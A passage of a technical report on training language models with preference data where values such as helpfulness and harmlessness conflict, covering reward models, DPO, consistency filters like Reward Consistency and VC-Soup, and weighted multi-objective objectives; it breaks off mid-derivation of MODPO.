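# Handling conflicting human preferences across several values when training language models

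## How values come into conflict in preference data

Language models acquire most of their abilities by learning to predict text, but this does not determine how they should answer users. Developers address that in a later stage of training, much of which relies on comparisons. A person reads a prompt with two candidate answers and marks the better one, and training then makes answers like it more likely. An answer may be better because it is more useful to the person who asked, safer for others, more accurate, shorter or more polite. This report calls each of these qualities a *value*, though many papers use the term "objective".

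Values often favour the same answer, but not always. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu et al., 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to make methamphetamine. A detailed, accurate procedure counts as helpful, because it does what the user asked, but also as extremely harmful. A refusal would be unhelpful but harmless. An annotator who has to choose the better response must decide how much weight to give each value, and the label records only which response they chose.

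### From choices to a trained model

The unit of the data is the *preference pair*: a prompt $x$ with a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). From many such pairs developers train a *reward model*, usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ for an answer. They need an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which only the difference between the two scores matters:

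$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an answer that scores one point higher than the other has about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the reward model then stands in for the people. The language model under training is the *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer. It generates answers, and an algorithm shifts its probabilities towards those that score well. The objective also carries a penalty for leaving the starting model:

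$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, called the reference. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers that resemble its training data, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

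Their own method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), pursues the same objective without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning stage. The objective has a known solution. The best policy takes the reference's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards, this gives the reward in terms of the policy: $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two answers to one prompt, so the extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss that needs nothing but the pairs and the two models:

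$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The first fraction divides the chosen answer's probability under the policy being trained, $\pi_\theta$, by its probability under the reference. Its logarithm is positive if training has raised the chosen answer's probability. The second fraction does the same for the rejected answer. The difference between the two logarithms, multiplied by $\beta$, is the difference between the rewards that the policy implicitly assigns to the two answers. The function $\sigma$ turns this difference into the probability of the recorded choice, the negative logarithm turns a low probability into a high loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the dataset.

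Before training, the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, if training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss on this pair falls to about 0.63. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the penalty from RLHF still enters through the reference model in the denominators.

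Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a larger step for pairs that the policy still ranks incorrectly. Swapping the two labels reverses the direction of the step, so a dataset that contains the same pair labeled both ways pushes the policy in opposite directions.

A single reward model gives each answer one number, as does DPO on a single pool of pairs. According to *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of how developers build alignment data, that number hides context-dependent trade-offs when values conflict, and optimization tends to favour whichever component is easiest to improve.

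### A separate score for each value

The alternative is to score each value on its own. Given one reward model $r_i$ per value, the *reward gap* on value $i$ is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score:

$$\Delta_i = r_i(x,y_w) - r_i(x,y_l)$$

A pair is *consistent* if the gap is positive on every value considered, and *conflicting* if the rejected answer scores higher on at least one value. Gaps are safer to work with than raw scores because any shift in the reward that depends only on the prompt cancels out in the gap. Rafailov and colleagues show that such a shift, whatever its size, does not change any predicted choice.

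Several public datasets record judgments on more than one value, and they differ in who judged and in what they judged:

- Anthropic-HH ("helpful and harmless") comes from the AI company Anthropic. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked crowdworkers to chat with a model and pick the more helpful of two answers in one task, the more harmful in another. The core set has 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness.
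- BeaverTails, from Peking University, has 361,903 pairs of answers that crowdworkers ranked separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness.
- PKU-SafeRLHF is a sibling of BeaverTails with 166,800 preference records. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, collected separate rankings on the two values and also single choices in which the annotator makes the trade-off.
- UltraFeedback uses no human annotators. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 score four answers to each of 63,967 instructions, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.
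- HelpSteer2 comes from the chipmaker Nvidia. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, paid at least three people to rate each answer on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, for 10,681 prompts with two answers each.

Each pair in Anthropic-HH has a human judgment on only one value, helpfulness or harmlessness, so a reward model has to estimate the gap between the two responses on the other. The conflict is still visible, since Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on one value did much worse than chance on the other. This is probably partly due to how they gathered the data, because in the harmlessness conversations people deliberately tried to elicit harmful help, where the two values are most likely to conflict. *VC-Soup* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scored Anthropic-HH pairs on both values and found that in a substantial fraction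 of them, the response that scored higher on one value scored lower on the other. Those scores came from models rather than people, so they will sometimes rank the two responses in the wrong order.

How often values conflict depends a good deal on which ones are compared. Across the answers in HelpSteer2, ratings for correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94, so they should rarely favour different answers, but the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness is only 0.06.

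PKU-SafeRLHF gives some idea of what is lost by collecting single choices instead of split rankings. Ji, Hong and colleagues fine-tuned three models separately on each type of data. The split rankings gave all three higher win rates over their starting models on both values; for the model they call Alpaca2, the harmlessness win rate was 94.0% with split rankings and 88.6% with single choices. But they used ordinary RLHF for the single choices and a variant that treats harm as a constraint for the split rankings, so the gains cannot be attributed to the data alone.

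When values are scored separately, it may also be unclear which of two policies is better. Suppose policy P averages 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, Q averages 0.5 and 0.7, and R averages 0.4 and 0.6. Q scores higher than R on both, so anyone who cares about these two values should prefer Q to R. The choice between P and Q depends on how important each value is to the person choosing. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of policies, here P and Q, for which no other available policy scores at least as high on every value and higher on at least one. Training can move a model to the frontier, but choosing a point on it requires deciding how to weight the values.

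### Noise, conflict and disagreement

Papers use "inconsistent" to describe three different things. *Label noise* is a mistaken choice that an annotator made by misreading the answer or hurrying, and would not repeat. A *conflict between values* is a property of the two answers, and it exists even if only one person labels the pair and does so carefully. *Disagreement* occurs when two or more people choose different answers to the same prompt, perhaps because they weigh the values differently.

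Careless labeling and real disagreement over values look the same in a single column of preference labels. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators choose answer A and 30 choose B. Under Bradley–Terry, the best-fitting reward gap between the answers is $\log(70/30)$, about 0.85, whether the 30 were careless or read both answers closely and cared more about harm. *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) makes a related criticism that standard RLHF assumes a reward model of the average annotator, and so ignores the possibility that different users want different answers to the same prompt.

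Agreement rates are just as ambiguous. BeaverTails crowdworkers agreed on 62.39% of helpfulness preferences and 60.91% of harmlessness preferences. For Anthropic-HH, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on about 63% of a sample of some 320 comparisons. Choosing at random between two responses would give 50% agreement. The BeaverTails annotators ranked one value at a time, so their disagreements cannot come mainly from weighing helpfulness against harm differently. They either made mistakes or had different ideas of what "helpful" means. For Anthropic-HH, Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers interpret that word for themselves. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), which sorted samples of contested pairs by hand, traces many of the disagreements to length, format, personal taste and the handling of refusals.

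To reduce disagreement between annotators in HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues clarified their guidelines, brought in extra annotators for contested answers, kept the three ratings closest to one another, and dropped the roughly 10% of samples on which helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, rose from 0.465 to 0.791 for helpfulness. Some of that gain came from better annotation, but some followed automatically from removing ratings that disagreed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that raters can differ through subjectivity or individual preference without having misunderstood the task, and they chose the two-point threshold partly for that reason. Zhou, Chen and He (2026) go further in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, arguing that annotators' disagreement may reflect expertise, culture or a legitimate conflict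 of norms, and that an average label can discard information a system needs.

### One pair, two careful annotators

A small example shows how a conflict within a pair can become a disagreement between people with no noise at all. Answer A beats answer B by 1.0 on helpfulness and loses to it by 0.6 on harmlessness. A person who puts weight $w$ on helpfulness and $1-w$ on harmlessness prefers A when

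$$1.0\,w - 0.6\,(1-w) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when } w > 0.375.$$

Someone with $w = 0.7$ sees a net advantage of 0.52 for A and chooses it. Someone with $w = 0.2$ sees a net disadvantage of 0.28 and chooses B. Both accept the same scores, and each would repeat their choice, but a dataset that contains both labels looks as if one of them made a mistake.

The general result behind the example is the author's own derivation. It assumes that people agree on the scores and combine them linearly, with non-negative weights $w_i$ that sum to one. A person then prefers the chosen answer when $\sum_i w_i \Delta_i > 0$. If every gap is positive, the sum is positive for any such weights, so everyone agrees with the recorded choice. If some gap $\Delta_k$ is negative, as in any conflicting pair, a person who puts all the weight on value $k$ prefers the rejected answer, and so does anyone whose weights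 are close enough to that. Leaving aside gaps of exactly zero, consistent pairs are therefore exactly the pairs on which all these people would confirm the label.

That weighting may not be one that any annotator uses. If every annotator puts at least half the weight on helpfulness, they all choose A in the example, so the pair is conflicting even though the annotators agree. The threshold also depends on the units of the scores. Doubling all the harmlessness scores moves it from 0.375 to about 0.55 but doesn't change the signs of the gaps. If every gap is negative, every weighting reverses the label, which suggests label noise or faulty scores rather than different priorities.

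Zhou and colleagues object to the weighted sums assumed here because they let a gain on one value offset a loss on another, and many people would not accept a privacy violation in return for a more helpful answer. The derivation does not depend heavily on weighted sums, though. On a consistent pair, nobody prefers the rejected answer under any rule in which a higher score never counts against an answer, including rules with hard limits. The assumption that weights are non-negative is less secure. Jang and colleagues built their experiments on preferences such as friendly or unfriendly replies, and answers for a schoolchild or for a doctoral student. With preferences like these, one person may dislike a trait that another person likes, which amounts to a negative weight, so the two can disagree about a pair that looks consistent on every score. People can also disagree about such a pair because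 they disagree about the scores themselves.

Some researchers keep all the conflicting pairs and weight the rewards, while others state the desired weights in the prompt. Others filter or rebuild the data, sometimes before merging models trained on separate values. Some keep the disagreement as information about what people want.

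## How conflicting pairs are detected

Few datasets include a human judgment on every value for every pair. To find the conflicting pairs in the rest, a developer has to estimate the missing judgments, usually with reward models. The developer scores both answers with one reward model per value, subtracts the scores to get a reward gap for each value, puts the gaps on a common scale, and uses a rule to decide which pairs count as consistent.

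### From answers to gaps

For *VC-Soup*, Xu and colleagues trained one reward model per value on that value's preference pairs. A separate team, Xu, Tong and colleagues (2026), mostly used implicit reward models in *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*. They trained a policy with DPO on a single value and computed the reward as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. They also tried ArmoRM, a publicly released reward model.

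Xu and colleagues illustrate the gaps with a question about whether people should be allowed to marry their siblings. One answer explains the genetic risks and the law, and scores 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.9 on harmlessness. A vaguer answer, mentioning that some cultures once practised sibling marriage, scores 0.5 and 0.8. A bare "no, not advisable" scores 0.4 and 1.0. If the first answer is chosen over the second, the gaps are (0.1, 0.1) and the pair is consistent. If the second is chosen over the third, the gaps are (0.1, −0.2) and the pair conflicts, because the short refusal is less helpful but more harmless.

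Scores from different reward models may run on very different scales, so *VC-Soup* adds a normalising step. It subtracts the mean score $\mu_i$ for each value and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma_i$, both taken over all chosen and rejected answers in the dataset. The mean cancels in the gap, so the normalised gap is just

$$\tilde\Delta_i = \frac{\Delta_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

Dividing each gap by the standard deviation of its scores does not change the gap's sign, so it does not affect a rule that uses only signs. It can substantially change the result of a rule that uses sizes. Suppose a pair has raw gaps of 1.0 on helpfulness and −0.6 on harmlessness. If both standard deviations are 1, the normalised gaps sum to 0.4. If the harmlessness scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the second gap becomes −1.2 and the sum becomes −0.2. The standard deviations also depend on the dataset, so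 the same pair can be classified differently in another dataset.

### Every gap positive, or a small enough angle

A pair meets *Reward Consistency*, the strict criterion of Xu and colleagues, if the chosen answer scores higher than the rejected one on every value. The criterion applies the definition of a consistent pair but uses reward-model scores in place of people's judgments.

The supporting lemma concerns multi-objective variants of DPO that put the other values' gaps into the loss. For two values, it shows that the second value's gap changes only the size of the training step on a pair. The step always raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. A positive second gap makes the step larger, and a negative one makes it smaller. So for two values, "no conflict" in the lemma means that the second value does not make the step smaller.

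The argument is weaker for three values. Xu and colleagues write that the step grows only if the pair is consistent, but in their formula its size depends on the weighted sum $w_2\Delta_2 + w_3\Delta_3$. With equal weights, gaps of 1 and −0.2 on the second and third values still enlarge the step. For three or more values, the argument therefore supports a rule about the weighted sum of the gaps more than a rule about the sign of each gap. With two values or more, it describes the step on one pair under one family of losses, and it doesn't guarantee that the trained model improves on every value.

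The *Value Consistency* score in *VC-Soup* is graded. It treats the normalised gaps as a vector and measures the angle between that vector and $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$, the direction in which all values favour the chosen answer equally. The score is the cosine of the angle:

$$\mathrm{VC} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde\Delta_i}{\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde\Delta_i^2}}$$

It runs from −1 to 1, and the developer keeps the pairs that score at least some threshold $\tau$. For two values, *VC-Soup* gives three reference points:

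- At 45 degrees, $\tau \approx 0.707$, only pairs with both gaps positive stay.
- At 90 degrees, $\tau = 0$, pairs stay if the two normalised gaps have a positive sum, so a large gain on one value can make up for a small loss on the other.
- At 135 degrees, $\tau \approx -0.707$, everything stays except pairs with both gaps negative.

The loosest threshold, 135 degrees, removes pairs in which both gaps are negative. These pairs probably have a bad label or score, so this setting removes suspected errors and leaves the conflicts between values in the data.

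### What the thresholds guarantee

The results in this subsection are the author's own derivation. With two values, the 45-degree threshold is the same rule as Reward Consistency. Write the normalised gaps as $a$ and $b$. The condition $\mathrm{VC} \ge 1/\sqrt{2}$ becomes

$$a + b \ge \sqrt{a^2 + b^2}.$$

This requires $a + b$ to be positive, and squaring both sides gives $2ab \ge 0$. Two numbers with a positive sum and a non-negative product are both non-negative, and the steps are reversible. Apart from gaps of exactly zero, the two rules therefore keep the same pairs, whatever the standard deviations. *VC-Soup* uses $\tau = 0.7$ in one experiment, which is slightly looser and also keeps pairs whose negative gap is up to about 1% the size of the positive one.

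Suppose that people combine the normalised scores with non-negative weights. A threshold between 45 and 90 degrees then determines who has to agree with the recorded choice for a pair to be kept. At 60 degrees ($\tau = 0.5$), the rule keeps a pair exactly when everyone who puts between 21% and 79% of the weight on helpfulness would agree. At 90 degrees, only people who weight the two values equally need to agree. At 45 degrees, everyone needs to agree, including people who care about only one value.

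*VC-Soup* adds that these readings extend naturally to more values. They don't extend with the same numbers. Gaps of (1, 1, −0.2) score 0.73, so a threshold of 0.707 keeps the pair although the third value favours the rejected answer. To find the threshold that does guarantee agreement, suppose that at least one of $n$ gaps is zero or negative. The sum of all the gaps is then no larger than the sum of the other $n-1$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that sum is at most $\sqrt{n-1}$ times the length of the gap vector. Dividing by $\sqrt{n}$ times the length gives

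$$\mathrm{VC} \le \sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}}.$$

Any pair that scores above this bound must therefore have a positive gap on every value. The bound is 0.707 for two values, 0.816 for three and 0.866 for four. It can't be lowered, since with three values, for example, gaps of (1, 1, 0) reach it exactly even though one gap is zero.

A threshold this high also discards consistent pairs. Gaps of (1, 0.1, 0.1) are all positive but score only 0.69, because nearly all of the advantage is on one value. With $n$ values, a consistent pair can score anything above $1/\sqrt{n}$. For three values, every pair above 0.816 is consistent, no pair below 0.577 is, and pairs in between can be either. The two limits are equal only when there are two values, so with three or more no single threshold reproduces Reward Consistency. A developer who wants every gap to be positive can check the signs directly instead.

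The loosest threshold, −0.707, has a similar problem. It keeps a pair with gaps of (−1, −0.1, −0.1), which scores −0.69, even though all three gaps are negative. Ruling out such pairs requires a threshold of $-1/\sqrt{n}$, or −0.577 for three values.

### Small gaps and lopsided gaps

The Value Consistency score depends only on the direction of the vector of gaps, so multiplying every gap by the same positive number leaves it unchanged. Gaps of (0.01, 0.01) get the maximum score of 1, although the two answers are almost tied on both values. Gaps of (3, −0.1) score 0.68, so the pair is dropped at a threshold of 0.707. Yet anyone who puts more than about 3% of the weight on the first value would agree with the pair's label.

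Reward Consistency gives the same results because it uses only the signs of the reward gaps. If these were raw Bradley–Terry rewards, a gap of 0.01 would mean that people pick the chosen answer 50.25% of the time, and a gap of −0.1 would mean that they pick it 47.5% of the time. Both preferences are weak, and a slight error in either reward model could change the result for either pair. One simple remedy is to require a minimum gap. Xu and colleagues tried keeping only pairs with a reward gap above 0.2, to guard against low-quality pairs that pass the sign test.

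Another approach takes size into account from the start. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, assume a dataset in which each pair has a label for just one value, which they call an aspect. They train a small reward model on each aspect and use it to estimate the gaps on pairs labelled for the others. They then divide the gaps by a high quantile of their absolute sizes and clip the results to between −1 and 1, so that a few extreme scores can't dominate. For a pair labelled on aspect $k$, the *preference divergence* is

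$$\mathrm{PD} = -\sum_{k' \neq k} \tilde\Delta_{k'}$$

where $\tilde\Delta_{k'}$ now stands for the rescaled and clipped gap. A negative value means that the other aspects, taken together, support the label, and a positive value means that they oppose it. The term comes out of the same algebra as DPO. If the policy maximises the average reward over all aspects, solving for the reward on one aspect leaves the rewards on the others as a correction, and the correction gives more weight to pairs on which the aspects agree. Zhang and colleagues use it to sort the data instead. They rank the pairs, keep those with the most negative values up to a fixed budget, and train on those with ordinary DPO. Under conditions on how well the trained policy separates the answers, they prove that this choice minimises both an upper and a lower bound on the loss they set out to reduce. Minimising two bounds does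 not necessarily minimise the loss between them.

Five pairs show how the three measures differ. The divergence column assumes that the label concerns the first value and that rescaling changes the gaps only through clipping.

| Gaps | Every gap positive? | Value Consistency | Preference divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | yes | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| (0.01, 0.01) | yes | 1.00 | −0.01 |
| (3, 0.1) | yes | 0.73 | −0.10 |
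| (3, −0.1) | no | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| (1, −0.6) | no | 0.24 | 0.60 |

Preference divergence separates the first pair from the near-tie, which the Value Consistency score cannot do. But it leaves out the labelled aspect, so the gap of 3 has no effect and the third and fourth pairs both fall in the middle of the ranking. It also ranks pairs without determining which ones conflict. Zhang and colleagues kept 30% of the pairs for UltraFeedback and 50% for HelpSteer. Keeping 30% discards many consistent pairs if most of a dataset is consistent, and includes conflicting pairs if very little of it is. With three or more aspects, strong support from one can also hide opposition from another.

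### How common conflict is

Xu and colleagues report that 60% of the pairs in HelpSteer2 fail their test on helpfulness and harmlessness. HelpSteer2 has no harmlessness ratings, so the harmlessness scores must come from a reward model, but they don't say which one. In a related experiment, they scored harmlessness with a model they had trained by DPO on 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF.

A 60% failure rate can't show by itself that most pairs in HelpSteer2 involve a real trade-off between being useful and being safe, because random scores could produce a similar rate. If the helpfulness score always favors the recorded choice and the harmlessness score favors either response at random, half of the pairs fail. If both scores are random, three-quarters fail. Many ordinary requests have two answers that are about equally harmless, and which one scores as more harmless is then close to arbitrary.

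Zhang and colleagues found a lower figure for UltraFeedback, with explicit conflicts in nearly 30% of its samples. They count a conflict when the preference on one aspect contradicts the overall preference, rather than when any two values disagree. One good answer can also easily combine UltraFeedback's four aspects, which do not include harmlessness. *VC-Soup* gives no percentage for Anthropic-HH.

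These rates are not comparable because the values, scorers and tests all differ. Under Reward Consistency, adding a value can also turn a consistent pair into a conflicting one but never the reverse, so a dataset's measured conflict rate can only rise or stay the same as more values are included.

An earlier attempt measured conflict for a whole dataset instead of pair by pair. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hummer*, trained a reward model on all of a dataset's values and recorded its accuracy $u_s$ on each value $s$. They then made one copy per value, trained each copy further on its value $i$ alone, and measured the new accuracies $\bar u_{i,s}$. If extra training on helpfulness makes the model worse at judging harmlessness, the two compete. Their measure, *Alignment Dimension Conflict*, averages the squared losses in accuracy and ignores the gains:

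$$\mathrm{ADC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{s \neq i} \big(\min\{0,\ \bar u_{i,s} - u_s\}\big)^2$$

Anthropic-HH scored 85.04 and UltraFeedback 67.23. If the accuracies are in percentage points, as the size of the numbers suggests, the square roots give typical losses of about 9 and 8 points. To see how this competition affects safety, Wu and colleagues measured the share of test prompts on which the Anthropic-HH reward model preferred a jailbroken answer to a safe one. Further training on helpfulness raised that share by 6.2 percentage points, and further training on harmlessness lowered it by 22.5 points.

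Wu and colleagues then built a dataset, also called Hummer, designed to have little competition between qualities. They used GPT-4 to identify 37 qualities on which the answers in 400 UltraFeedback pairs differed, and to condense these to six that conflict as little as possible: accuracy, conciseness, depth, empathy, tone and specificity. GPT-4 then scored every pair on all six, and they assigned each pair to the quality with the largest gap between the two answers. The dataset scored 14.35, or 11.04 with a sampling method that gives more training data to the weaker values.

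Most of that improvement probably comes from the choice of values. Hummer's six values don't include harmlessness, so it avoids the best-known conflict rather than resolving it. The measure also can't identify which pairs conflict, and it may count ordinary forgetting as conflict, since a model trained further on one narrow task often gets worse at others. Later methods that score individual pairs are more useful for filtering or rebuilding a dataset.

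### Whether a reward model can tell noise from conflict

Zhang and colleagues define conflict as arising "primarily from data quality issues" rather than from trade-offs between the aspects. This follows from their assumptions that a single true reward for the overall preference exists and that the aspects are compatible parts of it. Under these assumptions, a pair whose label contradicts the overall preference is misleading by definition.

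Treating conflicts as labelling errors is a reasonable starting point for the aspects in UltraFeedback, since an honest answer can usually be helpful too. It is much less plausible for helpfulness and harmlessness, since careful labelling won't remove the conflict in a case like the methamphetamine request. Zhang and colleagues show that training on the pairs with the highest divergence leaves a model worse than it started, but this doesn't establish that those pairs are mislabelled. Pairs that sacrifice several values for one would also teach a model answers that a general-purpose judge dislikes.

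Reward model scores alone can't distinguish a real conflict between values from a mistake. A reward model averages over many labels, so it can sometimes reveal a labelling mistake. If its score strongly favours the rejected answer on the value the annotator was judging, the label is suspect. But an annotator with an unusual idea of what "helpful" means would produce the same pattern. The ambiguity is worse when the score gap between the two answers is positive on some values and negative on others, because a negative gap may reflect a real conflict or an error in that value's reward model.

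The author's own calculation illustrates how much reward model errors matter. If two reward models each get the sign of a gap right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both signs are right for 81% of truly consistent pairs, and the other 19% fail the test. *VC-Soup* reports a similar accuracy, 89.9%, for its honesty reward model. At 80% accuracy, 36% of truly consistent pairs fail, and 16% of truly conflicting pairs pass because the reward model for the value on which the preferred response is worse gets the sign wrong.

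The same model can be applied to the 60% figure for HelpSteer2, assuming 80% accuracy and that each pair is either consistent or favours the chosen answer on exactly one value. If reward models scored both values, the true share of conflicting pairs would be 50%. If the recorded choice was taken as the helpfulness preference and a reward model scored only harmlessness, the true share would be about 67%. Xu and colleagues don't report which method they used, so the true share could be below or above 60%.

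Errors that the reward models share can instead hide conflicts. Reward models tend to favour longer answers whatever their quality. If the models for every value do this, they may agree on a pair just because the chosen answer is longer, and a conflicting pair can be classified as consistent. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues balance the training data between pairs in which the longer answer won and pairs in which it lost, and they subtract from the gap an amount proportional to the difference in length. Their selection worked less well without these corrections. Neither Reward Consistency nor the Value Consistency score includes such a correction, though a developer could add one to the reward models before applying either rule.

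### The test with different reward models

Xu and colleagues argue that their method tolerates noisy reward models because it needs only the sign of each gap, so small errors in the scores should seldom matter, and because an occasional wrong pair has only a local effect on training. The first reason holds for pairs with large gaps but not for near-ties, where a small error can flip the sign.

They also repeated their data construction on HelpSteer2 with four reward models, two trained on HelpSteer2 itself (in-domain) and two on UltraFeedback (out-of-domain). They then trained a policy on each resulting dataset. For each policy, they averaged the share of harmful requests it answered harmlessly and how often GPT-4o found its answers more helpful than the starting model's.

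| Reward model | Trained on | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original pairs) | – | 71.24 | 60.24 | 65.74 |
| Implicit, from DPO | HelpSteer2 | 84.15 | 62.85 | 73.50 |
| Implicit, from DPO | UltraFeedback | 85.00 | 63.10 | 74.05 |
| ArmoRM | HelpSteer2 | 86.65 | 63.47 | 75.06 |
| ArmoRM | UltraFeedback | 83.07 | 61.61 | 72.34 |

All four averages, from 72.3 to 75.1, are higher than the 65.7 for the original data. (Xu and colleagues report 76.06 for ArmoRM trained on HelpSteer2, but the two rates they give average 75.06.) The choice of reward model changed the average by up to 2.7 points, while the smallest gain over the original data was 6.6. Training in-domain helped ArmoRM but not the implicit model. This is decent evidence that the method doesn't depend on one particular reward model, although Xu and colleagues report no error bars for these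 runs.

The test is much weaker evidence that the reward models detect conflicts correctly, because it measures the final policies. Xu and colleagues also sampled new answers and picked the consistent pair with the largest gap, so the training data could improve even if many of the verdicts on the original pairs were wrong. They don't report how often the four reward models flagged the same pairs, and they don't compare the flags with human judgments on each value.

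Zhang and colleagues come somewhat closer to such a comparison. They selected pairs once with their reward models and once with the ratings already in the datasets, and the resulting policies performed similarly. But quite different selections of pairs can produce similar policies, so this evidence is also indirect.

BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF would allow a direct check because they contain separate human rankings for the two values. A developer could use these rankings to mark each pair as consistent or conflicting, withhold them from the reward models, and count how often the reward models classify the pairs the same way. Because the BeaverTails crowdworkers often disagreed with one another, the check would need several raters per pair, preferably with each rater judging the pair on two occasions. A choice that a rater reverses the second time is probably noise. If the raters repeat their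 own choices but differ from one another, the disagreement is real, and no reward model trained on their pooled labels could have revealed it.

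## Keeping every pair and weighting the rewards

A developer who has found the conflicting pairs can keep them all in the training data and decide how much each value should count. The best argument for this is that some conflicts, like the one over the methamphetamine request, are real trade-offs, so someone has to decide which value matters more. If the developer records that decision as a set of weights, other people can read, dispute and change it. With a single overall label, whichever annotator sees the pair makes the decision instead.

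Weighting also uses all the annotators' judgments. Any set of non-negative weights ranks the consistent pairs the same way, so information about how to trade one value against another comes mainly from the conflicting pairs.

### The weighted sum and its best policy

The standard method, multi-objective RLHF, replaces the single reward with a weighted sum of the rewards for each value and keeps the penalty for leaving the starting model:

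$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y)\Big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The weights $w_i$ are non-negative and sum to one. A weighted sum of rewards is itself a reward, so the solution that DPO relies on applies here too:

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y)\Big)$$

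The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Because the weights also sum to one, $\pi_w$ is proportional to $\prod_i \pi_i^{w_i}$, where $\pi_i$ is the best policy for value $i$ alone. It is a geometric average of the specialists' probabilities, so an answer that one specialist almost never gives tends to stay rare in the combination, unless that specialist's weight is small. (Merging averages the specialists' parameters instead.)

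Suppose a risky request has three possible answers, scored on helpfulness and harmlessness, and $w$ is the weight on helpfulness.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 1 | $1-w$ |
| Comply in full | 1 | 0 | $w$ |
| Careful help | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Careful help scores highest for any $w$ between 0.3 and 0.7, so the developer doesn't need to set the weight very precisely here. Below 0.3 the refusal scores highest, and above 0.7 full compliance does.

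The policy doesn't always give the answer with the top score. With $w = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting model that gives each answer a third of the time, the best policy gives careful help 79% of the time and each of the other two about 11%. With $\beta = 1$, careful help falls to 38%, so the strength of the penalty can matter as much as the weights.

If careful help is replaced with a weaker compromise that scores 0.4 on both values, no choice of weights ranks the compromise first. Its weighted score is always 0.4, while the better of refusing and complying always scores at least 0.5. At $w = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy refuses 42% of the time, complies in full 42% of the time and gives the compromise 16% of the time.

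This is correct by the usual definition of the Pareto frontier, since tossing a coin between refusing and complying averages 0.5 on each value and scores higher than the compromise on both. But half of the people who ask then get the full dangerous answer. Anyone who prefers a mediocre, fairly safe answer to this coin toss is objecting to averaging over answers, and changing the weights won't resolve that objection.

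### MODPO

Multi-objective RLHF takes a lot of compute because the developer has to repeat the reinforcement learning for every set of weights. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, add that conflicting values make an already unstable procedure less stable. They instead propose multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO), which uses a supervised loss like DPO's to aim for the same optimal policy.

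MODPO needs pairs labelled on one value and a reward model for each of the others. With two values, call the labelled one value 1. The formula for the best policy, read backwards, says that $w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2$ equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Solving for $r_1$ and putting the result into the Bradley–Terry model gives

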